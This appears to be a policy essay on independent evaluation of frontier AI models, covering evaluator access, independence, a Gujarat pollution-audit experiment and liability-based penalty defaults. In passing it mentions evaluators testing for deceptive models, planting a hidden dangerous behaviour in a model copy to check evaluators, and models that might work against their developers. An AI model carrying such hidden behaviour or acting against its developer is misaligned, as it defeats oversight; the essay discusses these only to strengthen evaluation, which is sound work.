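A test can itself cause harm, as the Mythos 5 runs did. UK AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and resumed most of its work about two months after reporting the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that before resuming, AISI tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. Tighter control may make some tests less realistic, because AISI had given the model internet access to match what a real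 attacker would have.

Developers can limit these risks without going back to black-box tests. They can let evaluators run deeper analyses through an interface that doesn't expose the model's parameters, and log everything the evaluators do. They can also give evaluators accounts that expire automatically and allow access only to what each task requires. Each measure takes staff time to set up, and few developers have people with experience doing this.

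Evaluators can examine the most sensitive material without it leaving the developer's premises. European Central Bank inspectors work at the bank they inspect, in a lockable room, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts examine source code on secured computers without taking copies away. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessment can be safer than remote testing because the developer doesn't have to send passwords or model access over the internet. But evaluators on site will also overhear conversations and see things outside their remit. Charnock and colleagues suggest separating them from unrelated work and barring them from joining a competitor for a time. American law already imposes a one-year wait before some senior bank examiners can work for a bank they supervised. An ordinary employee of an AI company may be free to leave for a rival at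 once, so a well-vetted evaluator might pose less risk.

In their earlier paper, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access may exceed these costs, partly because companies often undergo external assessment when no law requires it. This is weak evidence because most of those companies granted only limited access. The 2026 pilots are better evidence that deep access can be worthwhile for a developer, although Anthropic and OpenAI have far more security staff than a smaller company would.

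### Writing access into the rule

If a law required only "external evaluation", Larkfield could give an evaluator three days of access to the finished product with its filters on. The evaluator would probably find nothing, and Larkfield could truthfully announce that its model had passed an independent test. The public would learn almost nothing about the biology problem, and some people might trust the model more. A default would have the same weakness, since Larkfield could comply with it with almost no effort and would never need to file a notice that might reveal its doubts.

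A useful rule would therefore need to specify what the evaluator gets. For a new flagship model, the list should probably include a helpful-only version, the reasoning text, the developer's own results for the same risk and several weeks of testing. A minor update could need less, in line with the three access levels. Lawmakers can't foresee every kind of access that will matter in two years, so the list could be a minimum, and the evaluator could have a right to ask for more. The developer could refuse for a stated reason, such as the risk of leaking a security flaw. The evaluator could publish what it had requested and not received, so that readers could judge how much to trust a clean result.

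The rule should also apply to all developers of similar models. When evaluation is voluntary, a developer that gives evaluators access takes on risks that a developer refusing access avoids. Evaluators may find something embarrassing, and a court may later demand their records. For example, a federal court ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems. Charnock and colleagues worry that such risks could discourage well-intentioned developers from taking part or allowing deep access, while shielding those that do neither.

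If the rule applies only from release, it will miss the period when several of the 2026 incidents occurred. Larkfield might have used its model internally for months before 1 March, with broad permissions and little outside scrutiny. California requires large developers to give the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they can do those assessments themselves. A law could instead require a company to give the evaluator access when it first uses a new model on its own systems.

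## Who should choose and pay the evaluator, and are there enough of them?

A rule can guarantee an evaluator several weeks with an unfiltered model and still let the developer choose the evaluator. In the earlier example, evaluation cost a risky developer an average of $11 million with a lenient evaluator and $65 million with a strict one, while skipping evaluation cost $30 million. If a regulator instead chose the evaluator at random, and half of those available were strict, the expected cost of evaluation would be $38 million. The developer would then skip evaluation and pay the penalty, and an observer could again infer that its model was risky.

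### What an evaluator has to lose

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. Brundage and colleagues want fees never to depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough. Developers take part voluntarily and largely set the terms, so an evaluator that embarrasses one may not get to test its next model. The risk of bad publicity also gives developers a reason to hide problems and evaluators a reason to describe them mildly. Several contributors to the paper work for evaluation organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know these pressures at first hand. It is hard to tell how often the pressures change a result, because a conclusion softened to please a developer looks much like one that is simply cautious.

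An evaluator that is funded by donations and charges nothing can still lose access to developers' models. That would threaten the survival of an organisation that exists to test unreleased models, but it matters less to one that does other work. Buck writes, for example, that Redwood Research would be sorry to lose its official relationships with developers but could easily survive without them.

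In other industries, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Frontier AI has too few clients for an evaluator to stay below those thresholds. If an evaluator worked only for the four developers that named outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, and earned the same amount from each, each would provide 25% of its income.

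Individual evaluators have interests of their own. Many people qualified to do the work hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them. Evaluators may also hope to work for the developer one day, or come to like its staff. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls putting auditors at desks among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

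### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on whether these conflicts can be fixed comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

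The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify any that filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

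Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
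- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also checked some of the plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for soot and dust, and that 73% only just met it, but the colleges found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

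The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. These firms reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, where they could not solicit the work, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the experiment.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. Honest reports led to cleaner water only where plants expected the regulator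 to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where the excess was under 50%.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe, and without random assignment, auditors would still win business by being known for leniency. They estimate, very tentatively, that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

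In 2015 Gujarat extended the approach to the whole state, using software to assign auditors. According to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also end bargaining over fees and include random re-checks. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### How much of this would work for AI?

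Stopping AI developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators should remove the same temptation that it removed for auditors in Gujarat. Gujarat's old rules are a warning, because certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification achieved little while plants chose and paid their auditors.

Re-checks would be harder to copy. Two honest auditors at the same chimney should get similar readings because a laboratory can measure soot in a standard way, but two honest AI evaluators may reach different conclusions about the same model because their methods differ. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would mostly reward evaluators for running familiar tests. Re-checks could also miss the most likely kind of leniency. Auditors in Gujarat wrote down false numbers, but an AI evaluator under pressure would probably leave out a difficult test, and repeating the tests it did run would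 not reveal the omission.

Duflo and colleagues mention economist David Rahman's theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They preferred re-checks because pollution varies on its own. Rahman's idea may suit AI better. A regulator could have someone train a dangerous hidden behaviour into a copy of a model and see which evaluators found it. This would test effort as well as skill, but only on flaws someone had thought to plant.

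Random assignment also needs enough candidates. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms for the plants in the experiment. A lottery between two or three biology specialists would make little difference, and one conflict of interest could leave a single candidate. The developer would need the right to reject an evaluator for a stated reason, such as weak security, before handing over a model without safeguards.

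An evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, so randomly assigning a new one for every model would waste effort. Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year. Terms of that length might suit embedded evaluators too, with a new random assignment at the end of each term, before they grow too close to the staff.

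### Who would choose under each proposal?

Most current proposals for AI leave the choice with the developer.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions | The developer, which should use several | Anyone, if pay doesn't depend on the findings |
| Government licensing, as in the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a list of licensed organisations | The developer |
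| Public institute | The government | Taxpayers |
| Industry standards body | Nobody, since the body does the testing | Probably its member companies |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed price |

The AI Evaluator Forum tries to protect evaluators through the terms of their contracts. Under its conditions, a developer may not own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it. Evaluators could speak directly to the developer's board, publish their disagreements with its staff, and keep their funding even if their report is unflattering. The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use.

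Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in AEF-1. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A stricter standard could close those gaps. He also objects that AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access to pressure evaluators. This problem is more fundamental, because a standard for evaluators doesn't bind the companies that control the access.

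Licensing would keep out incompetent evaluators, and the threat of losing a licence would give the others a reason to resist pressure from clients. In Europe, the AI Office has held a workshop on what to expect of evaluators, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. But a licence doesn't guarantee reliable work, since Gujarat's auditors also had certificates. Licensing is more useful if somebody checks the evaluators' work, and Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could repeat evaluations, fine evaluators and withdraw their accreditation. Their model is the board that has overseen the auditors of American companies since the Enron scandal.

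A public institute doesn't need developers to pay it and can use classified knowledge about weapons. If it also had a legal right of access, it would have little to fear from angering a developer. Brundage and colleagues prefer private evaluators under public oversight. They doubt that governments can hire and keep enough experts or move fast enough, and they don't want one institution to hold so much power over AI. Soder, of the European think tank interface, wants the EU to support private assessors through grants and competitions, and to create or expand public evaluation bodies. Relying on a single institute would also be risky because its testing could be interrupted. UK AISI had to pause its highest-risk cyber tests in 2026.

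In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under a government regulator. In September, Rubio-Licht reported, citing CNN, that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. If a single body tested every model, developers couldn't shop for a lenient evaluator, and the body could pay its staff better than a government does. But the companies it tested would probably fund it and might write its first standards, and any leniency would affect every model. It would therefore need a board with a majority from outside the industry and a public authority that could reject its standards.

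The closest proposal to Gujarat's central fund is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, which calls for an independent organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers and a levy on the industry. They recommend none yet because there is so little evidence, but wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026. On the evidence from Gujarat, a levy, with evaluators assigned from an accredited list, looks like the best starting point. Insurers want accurate risk estimates, but mainly for losses they would have to cover, and an engineered epidemic could cost far more than any policy pays.

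### How many people can do this work?

Brundage and colleagues estimated that, at the end of 2025, probably only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI from outside the companies. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart had much less. These organisations have since become busier and probably larger. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described the wider business of checking AI products as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

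Evaluators specialize in different risks and methods, so they are not interchangeable. SecureBio works on biological risks, Apollo Research on deception by models, and Transluce on methods that look inside a model. Outside evaluators with private access have mostly studied biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and deceptive models. They have done less work on manipulation of the public, which the European Code also covers. Location matters too, because data laws in both China and the United States make it difficult for evaluators to work between the two countries. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are British or American.

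Money seems to be a smaller problem. Brundage and colleagues guess, with great uncertainty, that an engagement at their lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. If nine developers each released four flagship models a year, second-level evaluations at $1 million each would cost about $36 million in total, less than half of UK AISI's budget. A developer just large enough to fall under the Illinois law would spend 0.2% of its revenue on each evaluation.

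Embedded evaluation needs far more people. METR and Apollo Research each assigned six people to a single company in the autumn of 2026. Six people would have been at least 30% of Apollo Research's staff at the end of 2025. Two teams of six at each of nine developers would need 108 people, and the same workforce also has to test released models and invent new methods. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, a standard that six people could not meet even at one company.

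Legal risk could further shrink the supply of evaluators. A developer whose share price fell after a bad report might sue the evaluator, which is usually a small organisation. Brundage and colleagues fear that evaluators will turn down the riskiest models for this reason, and suggest carefully limited legal protection for evaluators that follow good practice.

### How scarcity changes each rule

While evaluation is voluntary, the few evaluators that exist can choose the work they think matters most, as METR did with GPT-5.5. Under a mandate, every developer needs an evaluator before it can release its model, and evaluators will feel pressure to serve them all.

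Suppose six models are due for release and the available evaluators have time for two thorough tests, each with a 90% chance of catching a risky model. If they picked two of the six at random, a risky model would have a 30% chance of being caught. If they instead ran quick tests on all six, that chance might be only 25%, and nearly every model would have a certificate. The thorough tests would do better still if the evaluators could spot the most worrying models in advance.

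A badly designed mandate can have little effect even when auditors are plentiful. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. The Center warns that a poor system could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public.

The European Code exempts signatories that can't find a qualified evaluator. If four developers wanted a biology test in the same month and only two teams were free, two of the developers could honestly claim the exemption. A developer could also make its own search fail by offering evaluators too little time or demanding too much secrecy. The AI Office could guard against this by asking to see the terms the developer offered and keeping a list of evaluators with free dates.

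A penalty default becomes less informative as more developers miss out on evaluation through bad luck. An opt-out default puts the least strain on evaluators, but mainly because many developers would opt out.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that evaluators are scarce because nobody has to hire them. Few people will train for the work, and few firms will invest in it, if customers are free to stop buying. Gujarat offers some support for this view. Its scheme was the first of its kind in India, and 13 years later dozens of firms were competing for the work. But they competed by selling reports for less than it cost to take the measurements. When the researchers offered a higher fee and checked the results, more auditors applied than they could use. A mandate can evidently create a supply of evaluators, but the quality of their work depends on the fee and the checks.

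The supply of AI evaluators may respond more slowly, since training someone to probe a frontier model takes longer than training someone to sample waste water. Still, Accenture's arrival at Anthropic suggests that large firms will enter the field even without a mandate. Brundage and colleagues also point to university researchers as potential evaluators, since many have the technical skills and could use the income. They warn that demand should not grow faster than good evaluators can meet it, because impossible demands encourage evaluators to cut corners.

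A government could use the exemption to build evaluation capacity. A developer that found no evaluator would still pay the standard fee into a common fund, and its model would be tested as soon as an evaluator was free. The developer would then save no money by failing to find an evaluator, and the government could use the fund to train more of them.

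## What penalty could stand behind the default, and has it worked elsewhere?

Some developers will go without an evaluation because no evaluator is available. A penalty default is meant to influence the others, who could hire one but would rather not. In the earlier examples the penalty was a sum, such as $30 million. A real government would have to impose it through a legal rule, and the rule's effect depends largely on when a developer starts to lose money. Under liability, that happens only if its model does serious harm, whereas a delay or a lost contract has an immediate effect.

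### Harm that nobody looked for

MIT researchers Yew and Hadfield-Menell (2022) proposed applying penalty defaults directly to AI in *A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation for AI Systems*. They intended the defaults to bring harms into the open and reduce them before they happen. Yew (2023) looked more broadly at rules that encourage companies to make harm more foreseeable in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Algorithmic Regulation*.

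American courts typically don't make a company pay for an injury it could not have foreseen, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). A developer that never looked for a danger can say that the danger came as a surprise. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) argues that foreseeing AI harms depends largely on how diligent developers are, and that they currently have reason not to be diligent.

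The defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict may be weaker than it sounds. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) found no lawsuit in which an AI developer had used it. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. He expects a jury would punish a company for releasing a model it admitted it could not predict.

Under a hypothetical penalty default, a developer would pay for every serious harm its model causes, however surprising, unless it disclosed the danger and its precautions before release. If it did, a court would ask only whether those precautions were reasonable. This rule should lead developers to disclose the dangers their own staff think possible. At Larkfield, the team that distrusts the biology tests could argue that a memo recording its doubts would protect the company, whereas under ordinary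 law the memo might be the best evidence against it.

Larkfield could get around this rule by disclosing everything. It might list four hundred conceivable disasters, with a sentence of precautions for each, so that readers could easily miss the biology problem. People would learn much more from the disclosure if Larkfield had to do something costly for each danger it listed, such as getting an outside test.

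### Six penalties compared

| Penalty for going unevaluated | Who bears it | If the harm could exceed the company's assets | How it could misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The developer, after serious harm | Much weaker, since a company can't lose more than it owns | Developers avoid creating evidence, or choose releases that are hard to trace |
| Presumption of fault | The developer, after serious harm | A little better, since proof of care can still save the company | Developers collect paperwork for the courtroom |
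| Loss of a safe harbour | The developer; victims of evaluated models pay for the protection | No better than the liability behind it | Developers shop for lenient evaluators and do the minimum |
| Waiting period or limited release | The developer and its waiting customers | Still works | The model stays in heavy internal use, or comes out as a series of small updates |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Developers that sell to government, and the agencies that wanted the model | Still works, up to the value of the contracts | No effect on other developers; agencies ask for exemptions |
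| Required assumption of higher risk | The developer, and users who meet stricter safeguards | Still works, and reduces the harm itself | The assumption is too vague, or no adequate safeguard exists |

### When the damage is bigger than the company

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for a catastrophe, even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to smaller firms.

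Developers couldn't escape that bill by having their models evaluated, so it isn't a penalty default. A government could turn it into one by applying strict liability only to models without an evaluation. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes something close to this, which would treat uncontrollable AI with broad human-level abilities as abnormally dangerous unless the developer had made a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Developers would then have a reason to keep and share records, so that they could claim a safe harbour.

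Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, argues for strict liability when AI harms people who aren't the company's customers and so can't take their business elsewhere. Weil also thinks negligence law is too narrow. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether the company followed standard safety practices but not whether it should have built such a risky kind of system at all. Strict liability makes the company weigh that decision too, and it doesn't require regulators to agree beforehand on how large the risk is.

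But a company can't pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause a catastrophe doing $200 billion of damage, and can choose among three levels of safety spending. The last two columns show what each level would cost the developer on average, in millions of dollars.

| Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Cost if the developer is always liable | Cost if a court accepts this spending as reasonable care |
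|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 |

Under strict liability the developer spends $10 million, although moving to the highest level would save the public $1.8 billion on average. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better because a careful company might escape liability. If a court would require at least $50 million of spending, the developer spends $50 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million.

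His figures also show a limit to this. If the court demanded the $200 million level, the developer would still spend only $10 million and accept the risk, since a 1% chance of losing $5 billion is an expected loss of just $50 million. A presumption of fault, which requires the developer to prove that it was careful, has the same limit.

Requiring companies to insure for more than they own would help, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually insist on a cap and may be unable to price such a catastrophe at all. Courts could also award punitive damages for smaller accidents when the precautions that would have prevented them would also make a catastrophe less likely. A contributor to the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* defends this idea, but admits that companies might focus on what is measured instead of the underlying danger. For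 example, a developer could become very good at preventing the accidents that reach court without getting any better at preventing an epidemic.

Liability is also poor at sorting safe developers from risky ones, because it falls mostly on the risky, while a flat penalty of $30 million falls equally on both. Suppose an evaluation removes all liability for a developer with $5 billion. If its model is safe, with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the evaluation saves the developer only $500,000 on average, far less than the $5 million it costs. If the model is risky, with a one-in-50 chance, the developer saves an average of $100 million and will pay $65 million for an evaluation and repairs.

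Only the risky model then gets tested. This is good for the public, but an observer who took a missing evaluation as a warning would suspect the safe model. If the risky model's chance were one in 100, the saving would fall to $50 million and neither developer would hire an evaluator. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a factor of two, so nobody could predict which result the rule would produce.

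A developer would also be relying on its own estimate of how safe its model is. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to release models will be those that judge them safest, even if that judgment is irrational. These companies would also see little to gain from an evaluation.

### What liability does to the evidence

A developer that studies a danger can later show a court that it was diligent, but its record of what it knew also helps a victim's lawyers prove causation and seek punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this legal risk discourages companies from investigating and disclosing dangers, and that strict liability only partly solves the problem because evidence of recklessness would still increase the award.

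Because victims must prove causation, developers can face less liability if they release a model in the more dangerous way. If criminals use a model through its developer's own servers, the logs may show it. If they download the weights and run the model themselves, a victim may never find out which model they used. Under negligence law, the developer must weigh this advantage against the risk that a jury will call the open release careless. Strict liability removes that risk because it does not depend on carelessness. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving weights it released, but a victim would still have to identify the model.

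A legal presumption can ease a victim's burden of proof. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have presumed a link between a company's breach of a duty of care and what its AI system did, as the Future of Life Institute (2023) described it. Victims would still have had to prove other parts of their case. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A similar presumption could serve as a penalty default for frontier models if it applied only to those that had not been externally evaluated.

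Ramakrishnan describes a penalty in which a developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages, to the victim or the state, if it had not employed competent and credibly independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable. Extra damages add nothing once the company is bankrupt, but personal liability would still apply to directors and officers, whom the bankruptcy would otherwise protect. For this to work, the law would have to stop companies and insurers from paying on their behalf. Directors' wealth would cover very little of the damage, but the prospect of losing it might still make them more careful.

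This penalty already exists to some extent. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts usually treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If most leading developers used outside evaluators, a victim's lawyer could ask why the defendant hadn't. But the threat would be weak until outside evaluation became common.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and should empower independent parties to make sure developers do it well.

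### Penalties that don't wait for harm

A waiting period costs a developer money even if its model never hurts anyone. Suppose a developer could release an evaluated model immediately but had to wait twelve weeks after finishing an unevaluated one. Larkfield would lose six weeks if it used an evaluator and twelve if it didn't. The extra six weeks would cost a safe developer about as much as a risky one, which is necessary for the penalty to sort the two, and would matter as much to a company close to bankruptcy as to a rich one.

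However, the wait produces no information about the model. If a developer feared the evaluator, it could spend the twelve weeks preparing its marketing and then release the model without fixing it. A limited release is more useful because the developer can sell only to vetted customers and must monitor for misuse. Neither rule limits what the developer does with the model inside the company, where several of the worst incidents of 2026 began.

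Developers would also look for ways around the definition of a new model. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and classifies the forms it might take under the EU's AI Act. A developer facing a twelve-week wait could release a flagship model as five updates, each too small to count as a new model. To prevent this, the rule would have to consider the total change since the last evaluation.

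Exclusion from public contracts is easier to introduce, because a government can decide what it buys without regulating anyone else. It puts the most pressure on developers that sell heavily to the government and none on a company that sells only to consumers. The government would also be tempted to make exceptions. If an unevaluated model were the best available for defending public networks, the agency that wanted it would soon ask for a waiver, and other developers would see that the penalty might be waived.

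The most promising of the six penalties is to make the developer assume a higher risk. Without an outside evaluation, Larkfield would have to protect its model as if it had failed the biology test. If Larkfield expected to fail, it would gain little by avoiding the evaluator, since it would need the same safeguards either way. If it expected to pass, an evaluation would spare it the expense of those safeguards and the complaints from biologists whose harmless questions the model refused. The public would have the stronger protection until the model was evaluated, even if Larkfield never explained why it had skipped the evaluation.

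This penalty works only where someone knows which safeguards to require. Filters can block many questions about pathogens, but no comparable measure reliably contains a model that might work against its developer, and users can remove the filters from a model whose weights they have downloaded. In those cases, the assumption would have to mean that the developer can't release the model, or can't release its weights. The rule must also specify the safeguards, but the European Code refers to extra uncertainty without specifying it and doesn't say which safeguards are required.

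### Rewards for being evaluated

Legislators often prefer to reward cooperation with protection from lawsuits. For a developer, losing that protection can feel much like paying a penalty. But if a certified model injures people and the law shields its developer, the victims go without compensation.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early draft of the California bill that gave civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified the model. The law firm Pillsbury described the protection as an affirmative defence to claims for injury and property damage, so the developer would have to raise and prove it. The defence would fail if the harm resulted from intentional misconduct.

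The bill changed considerably in the legislature. A California Legislature analysis describes a later version in which a new state commission designates "independent verification organizations". The state senate gave final approval by 37 votes to 0, according to Sen. McNerney's office, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* lists the bill as chaptered, meaning it has become law. The immunity comes from the 2025 draft, so a developer would be unwise to rely on it without checking the enacted text.

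Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give AI developers some protection from liability if they publish documents about their models. It would cover AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a specification of the model's intended behavior, according to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give written reasons. Lummis's office argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that this is not blanket immunity, because developers would have to disclose so much.

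Lummis introduced the bill on 12 June 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a page in AIP's tracker of science legislation, lists no co-sponsors and no later action. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

The RISE Act has two gaps as a model for external evaluation. A developer could earn the immunity with documents it wrote itself, and the immunity would cover lawsuits by professionals' clients but not by third parties.

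One objection to any reward of this kind is that a developer can decline it, accept liability and stay silent. A developer risks little by declining if lawsuits are rare, slow and hard to win. Liability deters least for the largest harms, because the company could not compensate victims for most of their losses. Safe developers expect few lawsuits and have the least use for a liability shield, so some may decline it too, and silence would then not reliably identify unsafe developers.

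Van der Merwe and colleagues add that even a conditional liability shield can stop safety practices from improving, since a developer that meets the conditions gains little by doing more. They think conditional shields deserve careful study and reject broad, unconditional ones. A shield would do less damage if it covered only the dangers an evaluator had tested and lapsed when the model changed substantially. The developer would still owe compensation for harm from an untested biological risk, however thorough its cyber tests had been.

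### Chemicals without data

The EU has tried an information-forcing rule on a large scale. REACH, its chemicals law, took effect in 2007. It bars companies from making or importing a tonne or more of a chemical a year in the EU unless they have registered it with data on its properties and risks. The law's heading for this rule is "No data, no market". The bar on release behind an opt-out default would work similarly, except that a developer could lift it by filing a notice that it declines evaluation.

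Before REACH, companies had to test new chemicals, but about 100,000 already on the market in 1981 could stay there without comparable tests. The authorities had to show that a chemical needed attention, and they put only 141 on their priority lists for assessment. REACH made companies responsible instead, with registration deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018. By 2018 they had registered more than 21,000 substances. The old system had produced nothing on this scale, though not every registration contained new tests, since the law lets companies use existing studies and requires less data on chemicals sold in small quantities.

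But Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported in 2018 that about a third of the registrations it had examined for the highest-volume chemicals fell short of the requirements. Companies could fill gaps in their data with results for a similar chemical, but they often gave too little evidence that the two were alike. European regulators originally had to check at least 5% of registrations in each volume band, and the Commission raised this minimum to 20% in 2020.

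A frontier developer that had to submit an evaluation before release would probably submit one, and that evaluation too might rely on the new model's similarity to an earlier one. But developers release only a few dozen flagship models a year, so a regulator could read every submission closely, which Europe's chemicals agency could never do.

### Warnings on everything

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before knowingly exposing them to any chemical on a state list of about 900. A business doesn't have to give the warning if it can show that the exposure is too small to matter. For chemicals that cause cancer, the usual limit is one extra case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime.

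At first the rule worked as its drafters intended. Companies usually gain from delay when a regulator is setting a safe level for a chemical. Under Proposition 65 they needed the level to be set, because without it they had to give a warning or defend their own calculation in court. David Roe, who helped write the law, wrote in 1989 that California had set such levels for more chemicals in twelve months than the federal government had in the previous twelve years. Some companies also removed the chemical from their products. The makers of Liquid Paper, a correction fluid, took out a toxic solvent and could then sell the fluid without a warning.

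Over time, many businesses found that posting a warning was the cheapest way to avoid penalties. Each missing warning could bring a fine of up to $2,500 a day, and private citizens who sued could keep a quarter of the penalty, while an unnecessary warning cost almost nothing. Hotels, car parks and restaurants put up signs, often without naming a chemical. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled against coffee companies over acrylamide, which forms when beans roast, and the state had to pass a special rule in 2019 to exempt coffee. Private enforcement became a business, with 688 settlements worth nearly $26 million in 2017, most of it lawyers' fees.

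If every car park displays the same warning, people learn nothing from it about any particular one. If a frontier developer could avoid a penalty by stating that its model "may pose serious risks", every system card would soon contain that sentence. California now generally requires a full warning to name at least one chemical. An equivalent AI warning would have to name the capability, the test and the result, but an outside evaluator would still have to confirm them.

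### Landowners who would rather not know

Karkkainen, whose work starts from how little regulators know about local conditions, has analysed America's Endangered Species Act as a penalty default. The act forbids landowners to harm a protected animal, which can include destroying its habitat. Since 1982 owners have been able to get a permit exempting them from this ban if they study the species on their land and agree on a conservation plan with the government. The default was severe, but the government approved only 14 permits in the first ten years. Applications rose sharply after 1994, when officials promised that owners who kept to their plans would face no further demands for land or money if conditions changed. By the early 2000s there were several hundred plans.

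Other owners removed habitat before protected animals could settle there. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) studied forests in North Carolina that could attract the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines. Owners with more woodpeckers nearby were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, because the penalty depended on having a protected bird.

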